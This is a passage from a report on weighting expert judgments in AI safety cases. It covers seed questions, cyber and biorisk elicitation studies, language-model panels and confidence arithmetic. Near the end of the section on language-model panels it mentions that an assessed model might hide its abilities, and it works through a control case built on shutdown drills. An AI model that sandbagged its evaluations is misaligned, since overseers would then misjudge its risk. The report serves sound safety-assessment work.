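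Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out how much this matters. With independent seeds, a calibrated expert's *T* averages about 3. Shared causes inflate that average, and the "design effect" is the factor by which they do so. With a design effect of 2, the average is about 6, and 20 seeds carry roughly as much evidence as 10 independent ones. The simplest correction is to divide *T* by the design effect before calculating the score:

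*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ *T*/design effect)

For Narrow, a design effect of 2 cuts *T* from 20.4 to 10.2 and raises the score from about 0.00014 to about 0.017. Medium's score rises from 0.62 to 0.83, and Wide's stays at 1. Narrow's weight rises from almost nothing to 2.5 percent, so the panel's answer hardly changes. The report on Narrow should change, however, because a calibrated expert would now do this badly about once in 60 tries, which is still evidence of poor calibration but much weaker than before.

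The usual software for the classical model already has a setting, called calibration power, that makes the same adjustment. Analysts had no principled way to choose its value, and Cooke discouraged them from using it to steer results. Calleo shows that the right value is one divided by the design effect.

The ordinary score should fall below 0.05 for 5 percent of calibrated experts, but in Calleo's simulations it did so for as many as 68 percent when the seeds were strongly related. Adding seeds made this worse. At one level of dependence, the share rose from 10 percent with 10 seeds to 26 percent with 30 and 62 percent with 100, because the score counted each new seed as independent evidence even though it added little information. The corrected scores removed most of the excess over 5 percent. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, however, they provide no more evidence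 than about 15 independent seeds, however many there are.

#### The 45 studies again

Calleo then recalculated 45 published studies with 453 experts. With the ordinary score, 75 percent of the experts fell below 0.05. That share dropped to 61 percent with an assumed design effect of 1.5 and to 53 percent with one of 2. The weights were steadier, because the expert with the most weight usually stayed the same; a design effect of 2 changed who that was in 9 percent of the studies. Still, a design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5 percent of the weight in 29 percent of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44 percent.

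These figures show what would follow if the design effects were that large. Calleo estimated their size in only three studies, which covered political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil and economic growth. The 18 to 21 seeds in these studies were worth about 11 to 13 independent ones, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 8 to 15. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who had answered every seed scored below 0.001. After the correction, the best expert scored 0.047, and the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated. Shared causes therefore seem to explain some, but not most, of experts' bad record.

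Better statistics cannot remove one source of uncertainty in the estimates. If the true answers are all higher than the experts expected, the experts may share a bias, or an unexpected event may have raised all the quantities together. An analyst cannot tell which from one set of answers, but can learn more by checking whether the same quantities rose and fell together in earlier years.

#### Better scores did not give better forecasts

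In the simulations, weighting experts by the corrected scores predicted the answers to new questions about as well as weighting them by the ordinary scores, or slightly worse. The ordinary score underrates every expert, but the experts it underrated most were mostly poor ones. The correction is more useful for judging an expert's performance fairly than for improving the panel's answer.

The optimized cut-off did not do well either. It put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, and the resulting pools predicted new questions about as well as equal weights. With no cut-off, performance weights beat equal weights by 13 to 19 percent on a standard measure of error. Calleo simulated the experts and chose their faults, so real panels may behave differently, but the result favors the practitioners who keep every expert in the pool.

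Shared causes also cast some doubt on the cross-validation results. If a worldwide surge affects every seed, it affects both parts of a random split. An expert who happened to guess high then does well in both, which makes performance weights look better than they are. This bias favors performance weights, while the one Cooke found in Clemen's test works against them, and the published numbers don't show which is larger. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split, which the published analyses did not do.

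### When to use equal weights

Statisticians have long known that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat, a result called the forecast combination puzzle. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are best if every expert is expected to perform equally well and every pair of experts is expected to disagree by the same amount. Real panels rarely meet these conditions exactly, but an analyst who has little idea which experts are better has little basis for choosing unequal weights. Weights based on a handful of seed questions may add more error than they remove.

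Equal weights are the better choice in these situations:

- There are few seeds, or they share a cause. Ten is a common minimum, and related seeds should count only for what they are worth. Twelve seeds with a design effect of 2 are really six.
- Performance weights lose in cross-validation. Colson and Cooke themselves suggest switching to equal weights for such a study, even if performance weights won on the original seeds.
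- The seeds test only part of the knowledge that the target question needs. A hospital panel scored mainly on AI benchmarks could lose its network defenders this way.
- Nobody did well. In the 33 studies, the typical advantage of performance weights was 54 percent when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and only 14 percent when it was below.

The last situation is easy to miss because the final weights always add up to one. In the political violence study, the ordinary method put 98 percent of the weight on one expert, whose score was below 0.001. A reader who saw only the weights would think this expert had performed very well. Equal weights would not have solved the problem, and a developer with a similar result should question whether it has any usable expert judgment. The safety case should therefore give the raw calibration scores along with the weights.

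Performance weights are easier to justify when there are ten or more separate and relevant seeds, at least one expert scores well, and the weights' advantage holds up in cross-validation. Few panels on frontier AI are likely to meet all of these conditions soon, because good seeds are hard to find. Performance weights without a cut-off are a reasonable compromise, since they reduce the influence of an expert like Narrow without leaving the decision to one person.

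The developer should write down the rule before anyone scores the seeds. Otherwise it can calculate the answer several ways and report the one it prefers, which in the example above would be 21 percent rather than 29. It should also publish both the equal-weighted and the performance-weighted answer. If they fall on different sides of the threshold, the panel has not settled the claim, and the decision-maker needs to see both.

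## How expert elicitation has been used on AI risk, and how well it has done

Few panels on AI risk have tested their experts with seed questions. Most gave every expert the same weight and had no way of knowing who deserved more. But some panels asked about things that have since happened, so anyone can now check those answers.

### From benchmark scores to the chance of an attack

A benchmark score shows how many test problems a model solves, but a safety case about misuse needs an estimate of how much the model would help a criminal. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts converted benchmark results into such estimates. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which studies how to measure AI risk.

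The experts considered a cybercrime group that gets into a large American company through targeted phishing emails and then has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at this step at 25 percent without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each exercise, they estimated the group's chance of success at the malware step if that exercise was the hardest its AI model could solve.

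Murray and colleagues invited twenty people, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. They worked in two groups, with seven and a half minutes to read about each problem and give an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The researchers later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts raised the figure from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent with the models of the time, and to between 40 and 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest problems.

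That last range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. Group A thought many criminals have little technical skill, so a strong model would help them a lot. Group B thought neat, isolated exercises have little to do with the messy work of real malware. On the fourth problem, the three people listed in group A first answered 40, 55 and 60 percent, and the two in group B answered 32 and 35. After discussion, group A's answers were 55, 60 and 60, and both people in group B said 33. Members of each group agreed more with each other, but the gap between the groups' averages had grown from 18 points to 25. With only one group, the result would have looked much more certain, and it would have depended on who was in that group.

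Participants also found the wording unclear and asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI's larger study, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine human experts made estimates for only one, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, the estimates came from the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

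The study gave the nine human experts equal weight and reported no seed questions. Instead, Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A high correlation means that an expert was less sure when the other experts disagreed, which is sensible. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole panel could score well and still be far from the truth.

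*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a more direct test of one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert. The team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent the expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, although three planted errors make a small test. The probabilities also described attacks without AI, where past cases can guide a reviewer, so the result is weak evidence of how well experts can judge what a future model will make possible.

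In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI increased the expected yearly loss. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it seemed to reduce the loss. Part of the reason lies in how the language model stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the study calculates an average as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage without AI is most likely $3 million but could be anything from $1 million to $20 million, with an average of $5.5 million. If the language model keeps the most likely figure at $3 million but narrows the range to between $2 million and $4 million, the average drops to $3 million. AI then appears to have made the attack less harmful, even though the best guess hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and errors like this are a good reason to follow that advice.

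### Forecasting an epidemic

The largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), came out in July 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives the main results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

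The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent with two safeguards: companies protecting their models against misuse, and a legal requirement for sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

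Most participants expected AI to reach the level of the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, before the study came out. This matters for the risk estimate, because an expert's overall figure is a weighted average of the risk with the ability and the risk without it:

overall risk = *p* × (risk with the ability) + (1 − *p*) × (risk without it)

Here *p* is the chance that AI has the ability in time. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent with the ability can't consistently put *p* above 20 percent, even if the risk without the ability is zero. Once AI proves to have the ability, the expert's numbers imply that the risk rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. The expert might instead decide that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than it had seemed, and lower the 1.5 percent. A later trial gave some support to this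 response.

### Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with internet access or a group that also had several AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Within the eight weeks allowed, 6.6 percent of the internet-only group and 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

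Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe what 77 forecasters had predicted before seeing these results:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists did worst, although they knew most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could partly be chance.

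The trial was small. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly five successes without AI and four with it. That is too few to show whether AI helped a little or not at all, but enough to show that the forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16 percent, as the superforecasters expected, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes less than one time in 200.

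Of the human panels described here, this one came closest to using seed questions. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes and picked out the most accurate fifth, which consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. These 15 people had put the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028 at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. After learning the results, they lowered it to 0.10 percent, and the panel as a whole went down to 0.2. (An outbreak counted as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.)

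The scoring was not a full test by Cooke's standards. The 12 questions appear to concern the same trial, so a forecaster who guessed that novices would struggle could do well on many of them. The cut-off of one fifth was also arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues say.

### A panel that keeps answering

Most panels meet only once, so nobody finds out which members have good judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members keep answering new questions. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science and medicine. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

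The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a later round, in which panelists forecast how much AI will speed up the development of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth round, in which panelists again answered a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. They also forecast how long a task AI models would soon be able to complete, as METR measures it.

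LEAP's short-range questions could give each expert a scored record that predates the developer's need for it, which safety cases usually lack. A developer could recruit panelists with good records and report their scores. But LEAP's questions are mostly about broad trends, so the developer would still need seed questions closer to the harm in its own case.

### Asking the developer's own staff

AI companies also ask their own employees for judgments, usually with much less formal procedures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, covers whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on most of the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that three months of improvements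 to the software and tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Sixteen people would be a small sample even if Anthropic had chosen them at random. If one in six of all suitable employees would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still include nobody who said yes about 5 percent of the time. METR made a similar criticism of another survey in Anthropic's case for the same model.

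A larger sample would not solve the main problem. Colleagues use the same tools and talk to each other, so 16 answers may reflect only a few separate experiences. Answering yes could also lead to stricter safeguards and delay a launch, which gives anyone with shares in the company a reason to answer no. Employees could be biased by this without noticing, as in the accounting experiments. Enthusiasm for the product favors a yes, so outsiders can't easily correct for the bias. Leaving employees out would be worse, because few other people have used an unreleased model for weeks on real research.

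The company could learn more from the same people by asking a more precise question. "Drop-in replacement" means different things to different managers, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a 2 percent chance from a 40 percent chance. An outside body could take 20 tasks that new researchers recently finished and ask staff, anonymously, how many the model would complete to the same standard without help. It could then test the model on five of the tasks and use the results as seed questions, which would help it judge how far to trust the staff's answers about the other 15. The three-month forecast can also be scored if the company reports, once the three months are up, whether anybody built the replacement.

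### Which studies tested their experts

| Study | Who answered | Test against known answers |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI pilot | 7 cybersecurity experts, 2 later excluded | None reported |
| SaferAI ransomware study | 9 cybersecurity experts | None reported; one separate reviewer caught three planted errors |
| Biorisk study | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | None reported; superforecasters had earlier records |
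| Laboratory trial forecasts | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters | 12 questions, scored afterwards |
| LEAP, second round | 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public | Short-range questions that someone can score later |
| Anthropic staff survey | 16 employees | None reported |

None of these studies used scores on seed questions to weight its main estimate of harm.

### Too low on capability, too high on help for novices

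Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

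The early success on the virology test fits this pattern, but the laboratory trial doesn't, because nearly everyone expected AI to help more than it did. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a repeat with today's much better models could turn out differently. Still, the result shows that people can underestimate how fast models improve on tests while overestimating how much a given model helps a beginner do laboratory work.

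#### What a shared error does to an average

Averaging does not remove an error that the whole panel shares, and neither does weighting if everyone shares it equally. In practice some experts share less of the error than others, and performance weights can favor them, but a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the estimates. In the laboratory study, the group medians for novices with AI ran from 16 to 40 percent, so no weighting of those medians could have produced the actual figure of 5.2 percent.

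Seed questions can at least expose a shared error, for example if most of the true answers lie above every expert's median. The analyst could then shift all the estimates upward. That would have improved most of the forecasts Todd scored but made the laboratory forecasts even worse. An analyst should therefore correct a shared error only on questions of the same kind as those that revealed it, and should also publish the uncorrected estimates.

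Adding panelists who err in the opposite direction can also help. A panel of both experts and company leaders might have forecast AI progress more accurately, since the truth lay between the two groups' forecasts. But company leaders benefit when investors expect fast progress, and on a question about harm, they may benefit from low estimates.

#### Does skill at forecasting AI carry over to harm?

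Superforecasters did worse than AI experts in Todd's comparison, but better than the experts in the laboratory study. One plausible explanation is that superforecasters start from what usually happens and expect modest change, which makes them less accurate when a technology is moving fast and more accurate when the question is whether beginners will succeed at something difficult. Seed questions about benchmarks would therefore have given more weight to AI experts, while seed questions about laboratory work would have favored superforecasters. A developer could change the panel's answer by choosing between these two kinds of seed question.

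In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

For a model that scores well on a test to contribute to an epidemic, it must also help real people do real work, some of those people must want to cause harm, and existing defenses must fail. Forecasters can build a track record on the first condition from trials like Active Site's, but there are few outcomes to score for the other two. The 15 most accurate forecasters estimated a lower risk of an outbreak than the rest, but nobody can yet say whether they were closer to the truth.

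A panel should therefore estimate each of these steps separately, using seed questions specific to each step where they exist. The analyst can then report, for example, that the panel did well on what the model can do and poorly on how much it helps beginners, and that it has no track record on how many people would try.

### Panels of language models

Human experts are scarce and slow. The SaferAI ransomware study, for example, needed weeks or months of part-time work from each of its nine experts. Language models can answer thousands of questions in a day, so several teams have tried using them as panelists.

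In an early attempt in February 2025, Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to estimate probabilities for the doubts in their cyber safety case. They had the model, a small one that others have long since surpassed, play 50 experts in 40 roles, such as economist or futurist. The simulated experts answered in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the previous round before each new one. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, partly because it gave less extreme probabilities.

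Barrett and colleagues then ran the panel ten times on each doubt. The panel put the chance that developers have incentives against shutting a system down at 67 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs. The standard deviations for the other doubts were between 4 and 7 points. The researchers presented this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose judgments vary.

Consistency of this kind shows that the procedure is stable, not that its answers are accurate. If a model has absorbed a mistaken idea from its training data, further runs will repeat it, and averaging a thousand of them will only give a more precise estimate of the same mistaken answer. Some of the doubts were also too vague to check. Nobody could observe whether "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has come true, so there is no outcome to compare with the panel's 71 percent. The panel also gave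 more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds, which rewards ignoring good arguments.

#### Newer models

In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Lorenz and Fritz tested much stronger models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other agents' scores, and asked for the hidden score. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

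This is a good result, but the task was fairly easy because the panel mostly had to place an agent among others whose scores it could see. On one benchmark, the panel's largest errors came when the agent whose score was hidden was better than all the others, which is the usual situation when a developer writes a safety case for its newest model. The ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark and model.

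Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human panels. On the questions from SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 therefore agreed much more closely with group A than with the other group, and nobody knows which group was right.

SaferAI's own comparison is more concerning. For ransomware, its language-model panel gave probabilities that were, on average, within 6 percent of the human experts'. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so two estimates that are each 70 percent lower make the result about one-eleventh as large. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the models'. The humans may have overestimated the risk, but a developer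 that used only language models would have reported a much smaller increase.

Professional forecasters have stayed ahead of AI systems in open forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they beat them in four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the difference in one could have been chance. They also led every individual AI system on a more recent leaderboard. Some papers have found language models equal to superforecasters, but those results came from tests on events that had already happened, where information about the outcome can leak in.

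#### Why five copies are not five experts

Giving one language model five professional personas changes its tone more than its judgment. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round answers differed by 2.4 points per question between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models using the same persona. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's answers, those on the same model almost agreed, differing by only 0.5 points, while different models still differed by 4.4. The spread of a language-model panel's answers after discussion is therefore a very poor guide to how uncertain the answer is. The first-round answers and the gap between different models are better guides.

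Different models can make the same mistake. One question in the ransomware study was about the size of a ransom payment. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and those victims pay $550,000 each. Four of the five personas on each of the two models started from 30 percent of $550,000, or $165,000, instead of the full payment, so a majority vote among all ten would have upheld the misreading.

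Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median. Reconvening a human panel for one ambiguous question would have been slow and expensive. For now, the best use of language models in elicitation may be to test a draft questionnaire, so that a developer can fix the ambiguities before any human expert sees it. An analyst can also use the models to find which assumptions matter most, by changing one and asking again within minutes.

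#### Weighting models by their scores

If different models deserve different amounts of trust, seed questions can help here too. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to panels of language models. They used multiple-choice exam questions, for which each model gave a probability for every option. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds. In place of Cooke's calibration test, they took the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct answer, averaged these, and set the weight in proportion to:

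*w* = exp(average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that assigns 90 percent to the correct answer every time scores 0.9. If it makes one confident mistake in ten seeds, assigning only 1 percent to the correct answer, its score falls to about 0.57. Each model gets a separate weight for each subject.

With three strong models, the weights made little difference. On the easier of two exams, a simple majority vote got 94.2 percent of questions right and the weighted panel got 94.0 percent. With seven models of mixed quality on the harder exam, the weighted panel got 87.8 percent right, compared with 83.8 percent for an equally weighted panel. The best single model was about as accurate as the weighted panel, at 88.0 percent, but it was confidently wrong on 3.3 percent of questions, compared with 1.8 percent for the panel. When Zheng and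 Zhang added fake experts that answered at random or were confidently wrong, most of the weight went to the real models.

These results support weighting when some panelists are much worse than others. They are weaker evidence about safety cases, because the seeds and the target questions came from the same exams. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not work as well if the seeds are unlike the target. In their test, increasing the number of seeds per subject from five to fifty raised accuracy from 85.9 to 87.4 percent, and few developers could find even five good seeds on hospital break-ins.

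A developer that uses a language-model panel should include models from several companies and report each one's answer and score separately. It should leave out the model that the safety case is about. That model's estimate is worth very little if the question is whether it is hiding its abilities.

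## Entering elicited judgments into the safety case

Once a panel has given its estimate, the developer has to make it part of an argument that other people will rely on. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend introducing any piece of evidence with a claim about what was measured, followed by a separate claim about what the measurement means. Their example comes from the Second World War. American analysts examined bombers returning from missions and counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to call for armor on the fuselage. The counts were accurate, but the statistician Abraham Wald realized that they didn't show where armor was needed, because they came only from planes that had survived. Most planes hit in the engines had not come back, so the engines needed the armor.

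When an expert panel is used, the measured claim is that particular experts gave particular answers to a question on a given day, which can be checked against the records. The useful claim is that the answer is about right. The safety case must support the step from the first claim to the second, for example with the experts' reasons and their scores on seed questions. A developer that just writes "expert panel: 90 percent" beside the useful claim has skipped this step.

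For the shutdown procedure, a full entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff will take the system offline within one day of an order |
| Kind of support | Expert judgment; there are no past emergencies to count |
| Question | Of 100 unannounced orders in 2027, half of them at night, how many would staff carry out within a day? |
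| Combined answer | Median 90, with a 90 percent range of 70 to 97 |
| Spread | First-round best guesses ran from 55 to 98 |
| Main reason | Staff rehearse every month, and an order needs only one signature |
| Dissent | One expert says the night shift lacks the password; logged as a defeater |
| Test of the panel | Eight of ten seed answers fell inside its 90 percent ranges |
| What would overturn it | Two or more late shutdowns in the next five unannounced drills |
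| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or any change to the shutdown tool or the team |

Before the drills, the developer should choose a result that would overturn the experts' judgment, and check that this result is much more likely if the judgment is wrong. For example, two or more late shutdowns in five drills would happen only about 8 percent of the time if staff carry out 90 percent of orders on time, but about 66 percent of the time if they carry out 60 percent on time.

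### Seven claims that must all hold

A leaf claim is usually one of several claims that together support a higher one. In the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues analyze, the seven-day claim requires seven others to be true: the three about detection, revision and shutdown, the side-claim that no time passes between these activities, and three more stating that the evidence for each activity is relevant.

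The product rule multiplies the confidence in each claim. The sum of doubts adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtracts the total from 1:

product rule: confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*₇

sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇)

| Confidence in each claim | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | at least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | at least 65% |
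| 99% | 93% | at least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | at least 95% |

Having 95 percent confidence in this branch, which is a small part of a larger case, requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each of its parts. Barrett and colleagues made up figures for illustration that range from 60 to 90 percent. With those figures, confidence in the branch is 17 percent under the product rule and zero under the sum-of-doubts rule.

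Confidence of 99.3 percent will be hard to justify through elicitation. An expert who gives that figure should be wrong about once in 140 such claims, and ten seed questions are too few to show whether the expert's error rate is that low.

#### What the rules assume

The product rule assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true does not change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues describe the sum of doubts as needing independence too, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that it makes no assumption about dependence. For example, suppose each of the seven claims fails in 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures. If no two claims ever fail together, 700 futures contain a failure and 300 do not, which gives the 30 percent floor. If all seven fail in the same 100 futures, the other 900 contain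 no failure. The probability that all seven claims are true therefore lies between 30 and 90 percent. Here it is probably above the product rule's 48 percent, because the same budget and some of the same people support all of these activities.

Asking experts for conditional probabilities can remove the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby rework the example as a chain: the chance of detecting the attack, the chance of revising the safety case in time given detection, and the chance of shutting down in time given both. If the experts estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, multiplying the estimates is correct even if the steps depend on each other.

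Both rules give much lower scores to larger cases. With 256 leaf claims, each held with 99 percent confidence, the product rule gives less than 8 percent and the sum of doubts gives zero. A developer who adds relevant claims to make the case more thorough will lower its score. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both rules, no longer recommend either for general use.

### Separate lines of argument

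When two lines of argument support the same claim in different ways, confidence can rise instead of falling, because Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90 percent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, so confidence is 99.5 percent. By the same rule, a developer could reach the 99.3 percent it needs for one claim with two independent lines of argument of about 91.5 percent each.

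The combined figure of 99.5 percent assumes that testing and analysis are independent. If the analysis catches only what testing would have caught, confidence stays at 95 percent. To account for this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined figure by their confidence that the two lines are diverse. If that confidence is 90 percent, they get about 89.5 percent. This seems too harsh, since testing alone gives 95 percent. If the only worry is overlap, the worst case is still 95 percent, and weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

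Shared causes therefore make a chain of claims more likely to hold than the product rule suggests, but they make parallel lines of argument less useful than they look. A panel that read the drill logs before estimating how staff would behave does not provide a separate line from the drills. An automatic timer that cuts off the model unless somebody renews it would be a separate line, provided it doesn't run on the same server as the manual switch.

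### Probability inside the claim and confidence in it

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of misuse causing over $1 billion in damage next year is one in 10,000, and is 95 percent sure of that. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that joins the probability inside the claim with the confidence in it:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

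Here *P* is the confidence in the argument. Suppose *P* is 0.95, the claimed risk is one in 10,000, and the risk would be one in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 1,700, which is six times the claimed risk. Lowering the claimed risk to one in 100,000 without raising *P* only reduces the overall risk to about one in 2,000. Most of the risk comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, so a developer claiming a very small risk should focus on strengthening the argument rather than lowering the number.

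A panel's answers can supply both a claim's threshold and the confidence in it. The expert who answered 20, 80 and 300 to the hospital question is 95 percent confident in the claim "no more than 300" and only 50 percent confident in "no more than 80". The developer has to pick the threshold the rest of the argument needs and report the confidence in it. It is easy to make the mistake of writing the median into the claim and then calling the claim well supported.

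### Weighing what a judgment adds

Suppose managers were 90 percent sure that staff would obey a shutdown order before the panel met, and 92 percent sure afterwards. The final figure is high, but the panel added only two points to what the managers already believed. Assurance 2.0 therefore weighs evidence by comparing belief before and after it. Two of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, named after the people who proposed them, are:

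Keynes: log [*P*(claim, given the evidence) / *P*(claim)]

Eells: *P*(claim, given the evidence) − *P*(claim)

The first ratio also equals *P*(evidence, given the claim) / *P*(evidence), so an analyst can ask for it in two ways and compare the answers. Someone might say that a successful drill raised their confidence from 60 to 90 percent, a ratio of 1.5. If they also say that well-prepared staff would pass 95 percent of the time and that, before the drill, they had put the chance of a pass at 90 percent, the ratio is only 1.06, so they need to reconsider one of the answers.

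This check matters because people confuse the strength of evidence with the probability of a claim. In a standard experiment, participants are told that 1 percent of the population has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. They are then asked how likely a person who tests positive is to be ill. The correct answer is about 9 percent, but the average answer is 85 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby think people are sensibly reporting that the test is strong evidence, although they were asked for the probability of illness. That may well be right, and an expert who answers "90 percent" during elicitation may likewise be reporting how strong the evidence seems, not how probable the claim is.

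The same reasoning shows which evidence to collect next. Evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose one daytime drill has left an assessor 60 percent sure that staff would comply in an emergency. The assessor gives a second daytime drill a 95 percent chance of success overall, and 98 percent if the claim is true. Success would multiply confidence by 0.98/0.95, raising it to about 62 percent. The assessor gives an unannounced night drill only a 70 percent chance of success overall, but 95 percent if the claim is true, so success would raise confidence to about 81 percent.

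Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold for how much weight is enough. Barrett and colleagues note that practitioners have to choose one to suit the system and the harm, which gives a developer a lot of room to choose a convenient one.

### Whether to put a number on the whole case

Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to settle the logic first, by checking that every step follows and dealing with each defeater, before anyone calculates. They still expect the final decision to be a human judgment about the whole case. They are cautious about absolute numbers because different assessors give very different figures for the same evidence, and because the rules for combining those figures don't account for how a particular system works.

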